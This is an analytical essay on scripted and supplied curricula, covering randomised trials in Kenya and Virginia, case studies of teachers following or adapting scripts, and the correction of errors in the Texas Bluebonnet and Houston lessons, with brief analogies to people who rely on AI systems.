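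The assumption that the scholarship worked only through enrolment could be wrong, since it also saved families money. But children who were likely to attend Bridge anyway got the fee relief too, and their scores rose much less. The World Bank and the philanthropies of Bill Gates and the Omidyar Network helped to fund the study, and Gates, Omidyar and the World Bank's investment arm had invested in Bridge, so some sponsors had a stake in the result. The researchers took no money from Bridge, and a lottery leaves much less room for sponsors' interests to affect the result than a choice of comparison schools would.

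The researchers checked for rote learning, which critics of scripts often predict, by dropping the questions that tested only recall. Bridge's primary pupils were still 0.80 of a school year ahead. On a test of divergent thinking, which asks children to come up with many uses for an object, Bridge pupils did neither better nor worse than the others.

The idea of a teacher-proof curriculum also comes closest to working at Bridge. In 2017, only 23 per cent of its primary teachers had a teaching certificate when hired, and their initial training lasted ten days. Bridge paid them between a fifth and a third of what public school teachers earned. Yet the gain did not detectably depend on how long a teacher had worked at Bridge or on her grades in the national secondary school exam. Studies elsewhere usually find that beginners are less effective and that teachers who know their subject well are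 more effective.

The effect seems to have varied between Bridge schools. Gray-Lobe and colleagues could not rule out that it was the same at every school, but their test was weak because each school had few children. A second method, which relies on stronger assumptions, estimated that schools typically differed by about a third of a year of learning from the average effect of 0.9 years. On that estimate, a school near the bottom of the range added about a third of a year, and the top schools added four times as much with the same scripts.

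It is hard to say how much of this the scripts achieved, because Bridge changed nearly everything else at the same time. School heads checked twice a day that every teacher was teaching the right lesson with the right materials. They also observed one full lesson a day. Classes averaged 20 pupils, against 34 in public primary schools. Bridge dismissed some teachers who broke its rules, and its teachers were absent less. The lower absence may matter a great deal, since researchers making unannounced visits to Kenyan primary schools had found teachers missing from class 47 per cent of the time.

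Within Bridge, larger classes did no worse than smaller ones, and the researchers calculated that class size would explain less than a fifth of the effect. The longer school day can't explain all of the gains either. The day was about two hours longer in the pre-primary years, where the gains were biggest, but it was hardly longer in the upper primary grades, where pupils still gained between half a year and a year. The effect of monitoring is much harder to separate from that of the scripts, because supervisors can use a script to check whether a lesson is going as it should. The teachers may also have followed the guides less closely than the company wished. In a survey by the Kenyan teachers' union and an international federation of unions, both critics of Bridge, only 52 per cent of its teachers said they always followed the guides, and a third said they did so "from time to time".

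Another Kenyan trial, reported in *Identifying the essential ingredients to literacy and numeracy improvement* (Piper, Simmons Zuilkowski and colleagues, 2018), compared three versions of a similar package in public schools. The first had teacher training and coaching, the second added a book for every child, and the third added structured lesson plans as well. Adding the plans raised scores enough to make the third version the best value, although it cost the most. The trial did not compare different kinds of plan, so it does not show how detailed a plan has to be.

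### How much to prescribe

RTI International, a non-profit that runs reading programmes in poorer countries, examined 34 teachers' guides from 19 of its own projects in 13 countries in *Effectiveness of Teachers' Guides in the Global South* (Piper, Sitabkhan and colleagues, 2018). RTI's staff described both a 235-word Nepali lesson and a 3,679-word French lesson for Haiti as scripted. Project staff reported that teachers with the longest guides struggled to read all the words, let alone teach the lessons.

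The researchers gave each guide a score out of 100. Half came from the number of pages per lesson and half from the number of words per page, each relative to the guide with the most. The Haitian French guide scored 82.4 and an Indonesian one 19.5, and the average was about 40. The researchers then compared the scores of the evaluated programmes with how much each had improved reading speed.

On average, children in the programmes read 6.1 more words correctly per minute, roughly half a year's progress. But for every 10 points on the scripting scale, the gain fell by 1.4 words. At that rate, a guide as wordy as the Haitian one would lose nearly all of the average gain, but Piper, Sitabkhan and colleagues rightly do not take this literally. The result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, and scripting accounted for only 12 per cent of the differences between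 programmes. The evaluations also measured reading in many languages, some with much longer words than others. RTI's newer guides are shorter, so the newer programmes may have done better simply because RTI had learned from its mistakes.

Another problem with the scale is that it counts words, so a page of background notes gets the same score as a page of lines to read aloud. The study found that long guides went with smaller gains, but that finding is about length as much as control, because a short lesson could still script every word a teacher says.

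The most useful comparison is probably between two programmes in Kenya. An early RTI programme gave first-grade English teachers about 1,550 words per lesson. Its national successor, Tusome, cut this to about 300, and its gains were far larger. Largely the same people designed both, although they had several years' more experience by the time of Tusome. RTI now advises developers to script the first lessons in full and then shorten the scripts as teachers learn the routine. It does not conclude that teachers should improvise, partly because its observers judged that most of the teachers' changes made the lessons worse.

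Jackson and Makarin (2018), in *Can Online Off-the-Shelf Lessons Improve Student Outcomes?*, tested a much lighter kind of supplied lesson in a trial with all 363 middle-school mathematics teachers in three Virginia districts and their 27,613 pupils. They assigned the teachers, largely at random, to get free access to lessons from a company called Mathalicious, to get the same access with some support, or to carry on as usual. Two districts chose some of the recipients themselves, but leaving those teachers out of the analysis made little difference to the results.

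These lessons were unscripted and nearly the opposite of Reading Mastery in style. In one, pupils watch a video about the history of football video games, sketch a graph of how the games have changed, and then compare the speed of real consoles with a prediction that computer processors would double in speed every two years. The teacher guides the discussion instead of presenting the facts. Each lesson takes two to five class periods, and teachers could use as many lessons as they liked.

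Most teachers used very few of the lessons. The company recommended five to seven a year, but teachers with access alone taught 0.7 more than the comparison group, and those who also had support taught 1.9 more. Mathematics scores still rose, by 0.06 standard deviations with access alone, which is on the edge of statistical significance, and by 0.09 with access and support. English scores did not change, as one would expect if the mathematics lessons were the cause. The 0.09 effect is small compared with Bridge's, but it came from about seven days of teaching and cost very little. Jackson and Makarin compare it with cutting class sizes by 15 per cent.

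The support consisted of a launch event, email reminders, an online discussion group and live web seminars in which the company's staff walked teachers through a lesson. Few teachers attended the seminars live, though some may have watched the recordings. Jackson and Makarin think that the reminders account for much of the support's effect, because teachers who meant to use the lessons forgot or put it off. If so, the support taught teachers little about mathematics.

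The gains went mainly to the weaker teachers. For the bottom 60 per cent, as measured by how their classes did relative to expectations, the lessons with support raised scores by about 0.11. The benefit shrank among stronger teachers and disappeared for the top tenth, although the lessons did not seem to harm even the best teachers. Jackson and Makarin conclude that a supplied lesson substitutes for skill that the teacher lacks. The results support giving supplied lessons to weaker teachers, but suggest there is little to gain from making the best teachers use them, at least when a district only wants better scores.

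### What the scores leave out

None of these trials tested whether teachers could still plan a lesson after years of using lessons written by someone else, and researchers who follow up after a programme ends track the pupils, not the teachers. Stockard and colleagues included teachers' opinions of the programmes, which don't measure their skill. Jackson and Makarin surveyed teachers about their job satisfaction and classroom practice, but the results were inconclusive because many teachers didn't reply and response rates differed between the groups.

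To test for deskilling, researchers would instead assign schools at random to scripted or self-planned lessons for several years, then take the scripts away from some classes and compare both the pupils' results and the lessons the teachers wrote. The trial would have to last long enough for experienced teachers to lose skills, and it would need a separate group of beginners to test for never-skilling. This would be expensive, and few governments have a reason to pay for it because they want reading scores first.

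In most schools, teachers improve over their first few years, so classes with a second- or third-year teacher do better than classes with a new one. At Bridge, a teacher's time with the company made no detectable difference to how well classes did. The script may bring beginners up to standard at once, as Engelmann said it would, or the work may teach them so little that they are no better after three years than after one. Both explanations may be true, and the trial cannot distinguish between them.

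The trials are even less informative about whether teachers catch errors. The average Kenyan pupil in the Bridge study was about 0.9 standard deviations ahead of a pupil one grade below, so suppose, in round numbers, that a year of 160 lessons is worth one standard deviation. Suppose also that four of the lessons are so wrong that children learn nothing from them. If one teacher spots and repairs all four and another reads them out as written, the first teacher's pupils will end the year 0.025 standard deviations ahead. Jackson and Makarin, with more than 27,000 pupils, could not reliably distinguish an effect of 0.06 from one of 0.09. Almost no trial could detect the 0.025 gap between a teacher who catches every error and one who catches none.

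A trial's result also depends on the comparison group, because the trial compares the errors in the script with those in whatever the teachers would otherwise have taught. According to research that Gray-Lobe and colleagues cite, only 40 per cent of Kenyan primary teachers had the minimum knowledge needed to teach the primary curriculum, and only 39 per cent could mark a fourth-grader's test with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Lessons that such teachers plan themselves will contain many mistakes. A script with 20 uncorrected errors can easily beat a teacher's own course with 60. In terms of the earlier model, the trial measures the total number of errors that reach the pupils, plus everything else about the lesson, but not the share of errors the teacher stopped.

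Bridge provides slightly more direct evidence, because all its teachers had the same lessons. If catching mistakes in them mattered much for scores, teachers who knew their subject better should have got better results, but teachers' exam grades made no detectable difference. Test scores alone can't explain why. The guides may have contained few errors, which is plausible because Bridge tests pupils up to seven times a year and uses the results to revise the lessons. Or the better-informed teachers may have noticed mistakes but read them out anyway, because the head would soon check that they were on the right lesson.

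In Jackson and Makarin's trial, the weaker teachers gained most from the supplied lessons, and they are probably also the least able to tell when a lesson is wrong. The average gain can therefore be largest where checking is poorest. The same would be true of an office where the least experienced staff improve most when they start using an AI system.

Averages also hide rare, serious faults. If a chemistry lesson leaves out a safety warning, the pupils' scores may not change, and the lesson will look successful unless somebody gets hurt. A researcher who wants to know whether teachers would notice the omission has to plant it or a similar one in some copies of the lesson and count how many teachers correct it.

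## Classroom studies of teachers working from scripts

The trials measured pupils, so evidence about teachers has to come from researchers who observed classes and interviewed teachers. They have learned a lot about how teachers adapt scripts, but less about how scripts affect teachers' skill. Their samples are small, and several of the researchers opposed scripts before starting their studies.

### Four beginners

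Valencia, Place and colleagues (2006), in *Curriculum Materials for Elementary Reading*, followed four new teachers from their last year of training through their first three years of teaching. All four had trained in the same programme, and their principals considered them capable. The researchers observed each teacher at least 17 times and interviewed each at least 32 times. They also studied the materials to compare the guides' instructions with what the teachers did.

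| Teacher | What she or he had to work with | At the start | By the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephanie, second grade | Compulsory structured programmes that filled all 90 minutes of reading time | Little practice in choosing materials or methods | Better pacing, with much the same methods |
| Hannah, fourth grade | A compulsory textbook with a detailed guide, 30 minutes a day, and permission to skip lessons | The weakest knowledge of reading of the four | More selective, and able to reuse the textbook's lesson pattern |
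| Charles, third grade | A district framework of goals and methods, plenty of books, and weekly meetings with colleagues | Among the strongest students on the course | Quicker to see what pupils needed, and planning more lessons |
| Dorothy, first grade | Hundreds of graded books, an optional textbook, and no colleague who shared her approach | Strong knowledge of how children begin to read | More critical of her own teaching, and regrouping pupils more often |

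Stephanie's main programme was Cooperative Integrated Reading and Composition, or CIRC, a forerunner of Success for All. Every week, the children learned a set list of words, read a story from the textbook, answered questions about it, wrote to a prompt and took a test on Friday. Stephanie found it reassuring that the lessons already covered the state's goals, and she thought it would be presumptuous to question a programme with research behind it. She also called the weekly routine "almost a little brainless".

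She did change some things. When weaker pupils fell behind, she gave them fewer words to learn but taught the words in the same way. When the class lost interest, she set time limits. She skipped phonics lessons that she expected to bore the children, whether or not they needed them. She made most of these changes to keep the lesson moving.

Hannah's school did not expect teachers to cover every lesson in the textbook, but she taught every story in order to the whole class, and she admitted that she didn't look at the guide before teaching. In one lesson, her pupils spent ten minutes suggesting ideas about families, which she wrote as a web on the board. They then did a page of vocabulary on the same subject. The next day they read a story about a family, and Hannah mentioned neither the web nor the words. She had carried out the steps without seeing that the first two prepared for the third.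 Most people who use AI are in a position closer to Hannah's than to Stephanie's.

Charles and Dorothy both found faults in the textbooks their schools supplied. Dorothy judged the first three books in her series far too easy, because children could guess the words from the pictures and repeated sentence patterns. She found the last three too hard for some of her class and too easy for the rest. Halfway through her first year she stopped teaching everyone from the same book, and kept the series for activities like a play the whole class could perform. Charles found his textbook too hard for his group, so he read the stories aloud before the children tried them and spent part of his first pay on easier books. Later he looked for a ready-made phonics programme and rejected several as "hokey", because he thought activities like making little dolls had little to do with reading.

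These are good examples of teachers catching errors, though faults of this kind show up as soon as the children start to read. Valencia and colleagues did not record whether any of the four teachers would have noticed a false statement in a textbook.

### When the guide was missing

In her first year, Hannah tried teaching without a guide. She bought a class set of a popular novel with her own money and had her pupils discuss it in small groups. The groups wandered off task, and the children took turns reading out their worksheet answers. She made the worksheets more directive and brought in books at a wider range of levels, but the discussions got worse and still didn't work in her third year. Stephanie was also unhappy with her few attempts to depart from the programme, which she thought lacked its structure.

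Valencia and colleagues doubt that either woman could have built an effective reading course of her own in those years. Engelmann would have expected that. But the critics' prediction also holds up, because after three years with detailed materials, neither teacher was much better able to work without them.

Hannah did learn from her guide. By the third year she was using the textbook's lesson pattern to plan Bible lessons, and she had worked out that short stories were better than novels for teaching particular skills. She told the researchers that the textbook had "gotten better", although it was the same textbook.

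Stephanie's case is less encouraging. At the end of her third year, she took a class on teaching weaker readers and found that it covered much of what she had learned in training. She had put those methods aside when she started CIRC and said she had forgotten them. This is the study's closest example of deskilling, although she had barely used the methods before she forgot them, and one class was enough to remind her.

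It is hard to know how much of this the materials caused. Charles and Dorothy began with more knowledge. They had also made their own decisions during teaching practice, while Hannah and Stephanie had worked under teachers who required them to use the same materials and methods. Schools and teachers may then have chosen each other for fit. Charles said that he wanted a school where teachers could make decisions. The two teachers with compulsory programmes also had far fewer books, and Valencia and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the mandate from the effect of the shortage. They do not report test results for the four classes, so "learned the most" refers only to the teachers.

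A defender of scripts would also object that Stephanie wasn't teaching CIRC as its developers wrote it. They had designed it for groups of similar ability in the third to sixth grades, but her school used it with a mixed second-grade class, all reading the same story. Some of her pupils were bored and many others struggled, which is roughly what the designers' grouping should have prevented. She learned the programme in her first week by watching a colleague and never read the handbook properly. She discovered that she was misusing parts of it only in her second year, when the school asked her to train newcomers. Success for All (2022) says its programme needs extensive, long-term training. To some extent, the study shows what happens when a school buys a script without providing enough training.

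### From following to adapting

Some teachers may take longer than others to move from copying materials closely to adapting them with confidence. Grossman and Thompson (2004), in *Curriculum Materials*, studied three new secondary school English teachers and two sets of materials, one for teaching the multiparagraph essay and the other a course called Pacesetter English. The teachers spent a great deal of time looking for teaching materials, and what they found strongly shaped their ideas about the subject. They followed the materials closely at first, then adapted them more freely as they came to know their pupils and the curriculum. A later version, *Learning from Curriculum Materials* (2008), proposes the same path.

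If the path is typical, a script is a stage that teachers pass through and little cause for worry. RTI's advice to script the first lessons fully and then shorten the scripts rests on a similar idea. But Stephanie had hardly moved along the path after three years. She had to keep pace with the other second-grade teachers and give the same tests every Friday, so she had little chance or reason to depart from the script. Grossman and Thompson also warn that new teachers tend to "latch on uncritically" to whatever they receive, and so would need practice in criticising materials, starting during their training.

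The two studies are less independent than they look. Pam Grossman worked on both, and both draw on long-term research with beginning language teachers, probably from the same project. Together they cover seven people.

### How teachers use and hide their freedom

Success for All is a good program in which to study teachers' discretion because its developers allow so little of it. Datnow, Hubbard and Mehan, in *Extending Educational Reform* (2002), put it at the "highly specified" end of the school reform designs they studied, but note that it prescribes only reading. A teacher who follows its script for 90 minutes may still plan her own mathematics and science lessons, which gives her a chance to maintain her planning skills.

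Datnow and Castellano (2000), in *Teachers' Responses to Success for All*, interviewed and observed teachers in two schools that used the programme. Almost all of them had changed it, although the developers demanded that they follow it closely. Some teachers strongly supported the programme and others resisted it, but their attitude did not reliably predict how closely they followed it. Many felt that it limited their autonomy and creativity but wanted to keep it because they believed it helped the children.

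This means that a class the researchers counted as scripted in the trials may have had a teacher who changed the script most days. It also means that asking teachers whether they like a programme is a poor way to find out what they do with it.

Moderate changes to a programme seem to do little harm. A 2021 analysis in Education Week found that programmes had positive effects of similar size whether schools followed them closely or only moderately well. The benefits mostly disappeared where schools dropped parts of a programme or never adopted them. These averages don't separate teachers who cut a dull example from those who cut the point of the lesson, but they give schools little reason to insist that teachers follow a script word for word.

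Some schools insist on the script anyway. Achinstein and Ogawa (2006), in *(In)Fidelity*, describe Sue and Rob, two new teachers in California who resisted the phonics programme Open Court. Sue changed the pace, left out parts she thought less important and used the time for novels and discussion. Rob had to use the programme when a new administrator arrived. He left for another job, and Sue had to resign. Achinstein and Ogawa call their behaviour "principled resistance" because it came from professional beliefs rather than a psychological failing. They also report that teachers who resist in this way become isolated. The two cases show that schools can lose such teachers, but not how common such teachers are.

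Andrew Huddleston and colleagues collected more such cases for Phi Delta Kappan in 2026, from 62 sources on teachers who resisted a compulsory curriculum on principle. Resistance grew as schools demanded more fidelity to the curriculum. Teachers who could refuse openly tended to be established. Mr. Morris, who taught middle school English, had tenure, Sally's principal respected her record, and Betty Bisplinghoff's pupils scored highly on standardised tests. Kelly, a first-grade teacher in New Mexico, had no such protection when he complained about Success for All to a colleague and an assistant principal. He faced disciplinary action, and his superiors refused to recommend him for a master's programme in leadership.

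Teachers seem to get the authority to depart from a script mostly after they have shown that they can teach without one. This is a sensible way to decide whom to trust today, but a beginner who starts in a strictly scripted school has no way to build such a record, so in ten years the school will have fewer teachers to trust.

Other teachers adapted in secret. Mrs. Morse, a fifth-grade teacher, had permission to spend two weeks on a unit about exploration. She needed longer, so she carried on and told her pupils to hide their books if the principal came in.

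Neither side says much about the harm done when teachers fix scripts in secret. In the earlier example, 500 weak checkers of the same script were almost certain to catch a given error between them, but only if the one who noticed it told somebody. A teacher who secretly repairs a bad lesson protects her own class but leaves the fault in place for every other class. The publisher may even take her results as proof that the lesson works.

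According to a colleague's account in Phi Delta Kappan in 2000, a kindergarten teacher called Rebecca had her principal's support in the mid-1970s when she ignored a heavily scripted reading programme that her district had bought. At the end of the year, her pupils had the district's best scores on the programme's own test. The superintendent, who didn't know she wasn't using the programme, invited her to show other teachers how to use it. She was afraid of losing her job, so she declined without explaining why. The next year a new principal made her follow the script, and her pupils' scores fell sharply.

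### Adopting and adapting

Poetter, whose two Ohio classrooms illustrated fidelity and adaptation at the start, uses "adoption" to mean teaching a script word for word and action for action. He blames adoption for a loss of interest, autonomy and joy in schools.

Where teachers read the script aloud, learning games filled the spare minutes, in most cases unsupervised. The script isn't clearly to blame, because as far as Poetter's trainees reported, nobody stopped these teachers from filling the time with something better. The teachers may have lost the habit of planning, never had it, or been tired. The trainees saw them for only three weeks, too short a time to tell.

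The two teachers who adapted their script had studied it first, whereas Hannah followed her guide without reading it beforehand. Adapting a script well seems to require closer reading than following it. But the trainee in the adapting class had asked Poetter to supervise her, so she was probably keener than most. He saw few discipline problems and thought the children had progressed each time he visited, though he gives no scores.

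Poetter openly opposes scripts, which he calls a "scourge", and has written a dystopian novel against the policies of the No Child Left Behind years. He traces his dislike to 1974, when he was in sixth grade and got stuck at the orange level of a boxed reading programme, too bored by cards about logging and shipping to pass the quizzes. But he accepts that districts have to use fairly standardised courses. In his view, local leaders usually decide how strictly teachers must follow them, so a state can approve a script without forcing anyone to read it aloud.

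His doctoral seminar shows how opinion of this kind builds up. In the spring of 2026, he had 21 students, all educators, write about their experiences with scripts. Their reading included Joanne Golann's *Scripting the Moves* (2021), on a "no excuses" charter school, and *The Allure of Simplicity* (2017), by Timberlake and colleagues, on scripts and equity. Other titles on the list referred to a "democratic critique" of scripts and ways of "challenging" them. In line with these readings, the class concluded that scripts cause boredom, obedience and fear. Its more interesting notes went against or beyond this criticism. They were that scripts sometimes give security to people who need it, and that teachers are now sometimes uneasy when a lesson is unscripted, which is how never-skilling would feel to a teacher.

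One of the students, a history teacher, later wrote Fenwick-Sanders (2026), in *Scripted Curriculum and Illiberal Democracy*. He compares scripts to the road atlas he kept in his car as a young driver, which was useful but couldn't warn him of potholes or traffic jams. The atlas stands for Ohio's model curriculum, but he also uses "script" for content standards, poems that a teacher sets every year and even a president's speech. Golann's scripts are largely rules for how pupils and teachers should behave. Findings about such different things can't simply be combined, and none of them is much help in understanding a Reading Mastery lesson.

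### Materials written to teach the teacher

Both sides could accept a script that also included explanations for the teacher. Deborah Ball and David Cohen argued in 1996 that teachers could learn from the materials they use every day, if developers wrote them with that in mind. According to the wiki article *Educative curriculum materials*, the "new math" reforms of the 1960s had failed partly because teachers did not get enough support to teach the new content.

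Davis and Krajcik (2005), in *Designing Educative Curriculum Materials to Promote Teacher Learning*, turned the argument into a set of design rules for "educative" materials, which are meant to teach the teacher as well as the pupils. These materials help teachers with the subject and with how to teach a particular topic, and they include the reasons for their recommendations. Davis (2017), in *Educative curriculum materials and the Next Generation Science Standards*, separated the ordinary lesson from the features that developers add for the teacher.

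In Amy's lesson on main ideas, for example, a note could explain why the early passages need a counter-example. Amy could then replace a passage without spoiling the lesson, and she might notice the next badly chosen set of examples herself.

Explanations alone may not be enough for teachers to learn from a guide. Remillard (2000) studied two fourth-grade teachers during their first year with a new mathematics textbook. The teachers learned when they had to analyse their pupils and the tasks and then decide what to do next. If that is right, a guide that explains every step but leaves teachers no decisions to make gives them no occasion to learn from it.

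In the best test of the idea, researchers added notes for the teacher to two commercial science units, on ecosystems and electric circuits. They randomly assigned 20 elementary schools, with 50 participating teachers, to use either the annotated units or the originals. Both groups of teachers knew more science after teaching the units, but those with the notes gained no more than the others. Their pupils also did no better on the multiple-choice science tests, but they gained about 0.27 standard deviations more on one question that asked them to make a prediction and justify it.

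Observations in a few of the classrooms help explain the result. Two teachers used the notes on predictions, and their pupils learned to give reasons. A third teacher ignored the same notes, and her pupils were no better at giving reasons than pupils whose teachers had no notes. One teacher with decades of experience thought she didn't need the advice on reading. Teachers liked samples of pupils' work, and short stories about a fictional teacher's decisions, more than pages of definitions.

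Roblin, Schunn and McKenney (2017) found a similar pattern when they reviewed research on science materials. Teachers did better with materials that set out the standards and recommended teaching strategies. However, relatively few of the studies had measured anything about the teachers. The case studies in *An exploration of teacher learning from an educative reform-oriented curriculum* show that teachers adapt the same course of this kind in different ways, and that their changes can defeat its purpose.

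Explanations therefore help the people who read them, but many people don't read them. An organisation that relies on an AI system's explanations to keep its staff skilled should likewise expect many of its staff to skip them.

### Deskilling, never-skilling or neither

The evidence for deskilling is thin, mainly because hardly anyone in these studies was a veteran whom researchers had observed before the script arrived. In a widely cited 1987 study, Shannon called textbook programmes "deskilling", but Valencia and colleagues also mention several studies in which teachers largely decided for themselves when and how to use such programmes. Rebecca's story suggests that an experienced teacher's skill can survive. After a few years of teaching from the script, she took a year's leave, came back and persuaded her superiors to let her teach in her own way again. However, the story includes no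 scores for her later classes, and her colleague recalled it about 25 years later.

Studies of resistance would be unlikely to detect deskilling even if it were widespread. Huddleston and colleagues looked for teachers who objected to a script on professional grounds, and such teachers still have a clear idea of how they would teach without it. A teacher who had lost that idea would follow the script contentedly and never appear in their 62 sources.

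Never-skilling has better support, mostly from Stephanie and Hannah, who became competent with their materials but remained weak without them. At Bridge, a teacher's time with the company made no detectable difference to pupils' scores, which is consistent with this. But Stephanie and Hannah started with less knowledge or less practice than Charles and Dorothy, and their schools had few resources and gave them little help. They might have been just as weak after three years of planning their own lessons, and their pupils would have had bad lessons during that time.

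Many authors are hostile to scripted teaching, which is a reason for some caution about their findings, but findings that go against an author's views are usually more reliable. Santoro (2016) describes "fidelity" as a weapon against teachers' intelligence, so she is likely to choose examples that fit. Valencia and colleagues also have doubts about mandates, yet they report that Stephanie floundered when she left her programme and that Hannah learned from hers.

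Santoro's own example poses a different problem for the critics. Jason, a teacher in a high-profile district, had nearly all his training and his whole career after the No Child Left Behind Act, so he had never taught without high-stakes tests and heavy standardisation. He still objected to his district's scripted course, although on a simple account of never-skilling he should have had no independent judgment to defend.

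## Cases in which mandated lessons contained errors

Dorothy and Charles were using their judgment when they rejected books as too easy or too hard, and a colleague might have disagreed. A wrong answer in an answer key is a simpler fault. Such mistakes seldom make the news, but two cases in Texas were large enough that journalists and officials asked who noticed the errors, when, and what they could do about them.

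### Bluebonnet

Bluebonnet Learning is a set of reading and mathematics courses that the Texas Education Agency developed. Districts choose whether to use it and get $60 per pupil if they do, so only teachers whose district or school has adopted it have to teach it. It became nationally known for the Bible stories in its reading lessons. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that about a quarter of the state's districts, with some 400,000 pupils, planned to use at least part of the reading course.

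Bluebonnet is probably less tightly scripted than Reading Mastery. In the Reading League's *Bluebonnet Learning Curriculum Navigation Report Publisher Response* (2026), the publisher describes "consistent teacher-led chaining routines" for first and second grade, in which children blend sounds and swap one for another to make new words. Such a routine fixes the activity and its order, but not necessarily the teacher's words. This difference matters little for catching errors, because a teacher depends on the supplied pages, slides and answer keys whether or not she also reads from a script.

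| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The State Board of Education, which approves teaching materials, narrowly approves Bluebonnet |
| August 2025 | The first school year with the approved courses begins |
| 29 January 2026 | A committee of the board backs the agency's request to change the text |
| 30 January 2026 | The full board postpones its vote so that members can read the list of changes |
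| 25 February 2026 | The board approves the changes by 9 votes to 6 |
| Late March 2026 | Deadline for correcting the online version |
| Before the 2026–27 school year | Corrected printed books due |

Board members counted roughly 4,200 corrections, while Jake Kobersky, the agency's spokesman, told the Associated Press there were about 1,900, in a story WTOP ran as *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas’ Bible-infused curriculum*. The larger figure seems to count the same correction more than once, because a wrong page number can appear in the teacher guide, the pupil's workbook and other documents, and the agency has to submit every edit to the board individually. It is unclear from the story whether Kobersky's 1,900 also includes some duplicates. If it does, the number of separate mistakes is lower still.

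Neither figure is a count of factual errors. The list included 547 requests to replace images that had licensing problems, as well as typos, formatting errors and improvements that teachers had suggested. Colin Dempsey, the agency official who helps run the state's review of teaching materials, called the factual errors "minimal" but gave no number.

Four other publishers asked for a combined 16 edits at about the same time. They are almost certainly Agile Mind, Just Right Reader, OpenStax and Really Great Reading, the companies that the Texas State Board of Education's *Report of the State Board of Education Committee on Instruction* (2026) lists beside the agency. The comparison makes them look somewhat better than it should, because Bluebonnet has many more parts, and its edits covered more than 2,100 of them, about two each. Publishers may also bundle changes. In one mathematics programme's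 log on the Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval* site, a single entry replaces every mention of "expanded form" in a teacher's guide. But even 1,900 is more than a hundred times 16, and the chair of the board's instruction committee said she had never seen corrections in the thousands.

### Who noticed, and what they could do

Teachers and officials found the errors after the lessons had reached classrooms. Some of the complaints, which the Texas Tribune obtained through a public records request, were about missing pages, wrong answer keys and books that fell apart. One administrator wrote that the "disaster" had doubled the teachers' workload. *Errors in Texas-developed learning materials will cost millions* (Edison, 2026) quotes a teacher whose handwriting slides were in a different order from the workbook, and an administrator who could not find a story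 about Carlo and Leonardo that the teacher guide assigned.

Nothing here suggests that supplied lessons had made these teachers unable to see mistakes. But nearly all the faults they describe, such as a missing story, would stop a lesson, whereas a false date would not. Teachers also can't tell whether the state has a licence for a photograph, so the 547 image problems needed a different kind of checker.

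According to the Texas Education Agency, a teacher who finds a mistake can report it in the "Submit Feedback" section of the online portal or, if it is urgent, open a help-desk ticket. Members of the public can fill in the agency's *Public Comment Submission Form for Approved Instructional Materials*, with a separate form for each programme. The agency sends these comments to the publisher for a reply and gives them to the board at its next meeting. The text can change only after the board votes, so the faulty version stays in use until then.

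Suppose a teacher reported a wrong answer in September 2025. She could correct it for her own class that morning, but the online version would not be corrected until late March, and the printed workbook not until the next school year, when her pupils had moved up a grade. In the meantime, every other teacher would have to find the mistake alone. From March, the online and printed versions would also differ, which may be part of the mid-year burden on schools that Sheffield (2026) describes in *SBOE special-called meeting highlights philosophical divides*, written for a Texas teachers' association.

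The board has good reason to insist on a vote, because otherwise a publisher could win approval for one text and then quietly replace it with another. Bluebonnet's critics would hardly want the agency to rewrite the religious passages unannounced. But schools can be warned about errors without changing the approved text. Sending every school a list of errors as they are confirmed would let teachers correct their copies by hand and leave the board in control of the text.

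### Signatures, reviewers and costs

Before submitting materials, Texas publishers sign affidavits that the authors have checked them for errors. Two Democratic board members raised this in January because they wanted the agency held to the same standard as everyone else. Dempsey also said that the state's own review included looking for errors. So the lessons should have passed at least two checks before they reached teachers.

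The review does catch small errors. The Texas Education Agency's *IMRA 2024 Required Corrections* lists a kindergarten feedback sheet from the publisher Savvas that had "Narrative Writing" in its title instead of "Informational Writing". A reviewer noticed the mistake, and the publisher corrected it. Outside experts can also find many errors before a book reaches a class. Education Week's *Texas Commission Slams Mexican-American Text* (2016) reports that seven professors and a high school teacher listed 141 errors in one proposed textbook. However, a board member who wanted to reject the book had recruited them, and their list included passages they considered racially charged as well as plain mistakes.

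The agency has since raised its number of reviewers from five to eight. If each reviewer had an independent 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of noticing a given error, five would miss 59 per cent of the errors and eight would miss 43 per cent. That is a real improvement, but teachers would still have many errors to find. Reviewers who follow the same checklist would tend to miss the same errors, so the true gain is probably smaller.

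Publishers have a financial reason to check carefully. *Texas education board approves more than 4,000 corrections to Bible-infused Bluebonnet curriculum* (FOX 7 Austin, 2026) reports that Pam Little, the board's Republican vice chair and a former publishing executive, told the board at its February meeting that some publishers had been fined up to $200,000 for errors. A private publisher would also have had to pay for its own corrections, Dempsey explained in *State Board of Education approves over 4,200 updates and fixes* (Pearson, 2026). In this case the state was the publisher, and the board's rules set no penalty for that. Taxpayers will pay up to $8.4 million to print and ship new books and dispose of the old ones. Kobersky told Edison that the agency had fired the vendor responsible and that future contracts would make vendors pay for their errors.

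Signing an affidavit takes little effort, and someone who signs one for a very large course can hardly have read all of it closely. The new contracts may do more, because they put the cost of a mistake on the company that can most easily prevent it, but they don't help a teacher who finds a mistake in September.

### Houston

In June 2023 the state took over the Houston Independent School District, the largest in Texas, and appointed Mike Miles as superintendent. That autumn he introduced the New Education System at 85 schools. The central office supplies the lesson plans and slides. Each lesson ends with a timed five-question quiz called the Demonstration of Learning. Pupils who pass leave for independent work, while the others stay with the teacher.

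In early autumn someone sent a local television station an image, also circulating on social media, of an eighth-grade lesson that asked pupils to summarise a sexually explicit scene from a book by Maya Angelou. KPRC 2's *HISD superintendent says he will pay ‘teacher experts’ to review curriculum* (2023) reports that Miles said the district had found and corrected the problem before any pupil saw it. Teachers told KHOU 11, another station, that packets for pupils had contained such extracts, so it is disputed whether the lesson reached a class. The district blamed "isolated human error".

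Miles promised that the district would employ 32 teachers to spend half their time reviewing the curriculum. He would also ask teachers across the district for comments, to "catch errors more quickly so teachers don't have to". This is a reasonable aim, since one good central check spares hundreds of teachers the same work. But it also implies that checking is no longer their job, and they may stop looking for errors, as Bainbridge's operators did.

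At the time, teachers were still reviewing, correcting and rewriting the supplied material into the night, according to Corina Ortiz of the Houston Federation of Teachers, quoted in ABC 17 News' *Inappropriate reading assignment ends up in 8th-grade classrooms*. She blamed cuts in the curriculum department and said the district had refused the union's offer of specialists. The union opposed Miles's changes, so its account may be too negative, but the district's decision to hire 32 reviewers suggests that the existing review process wasn't good enough.

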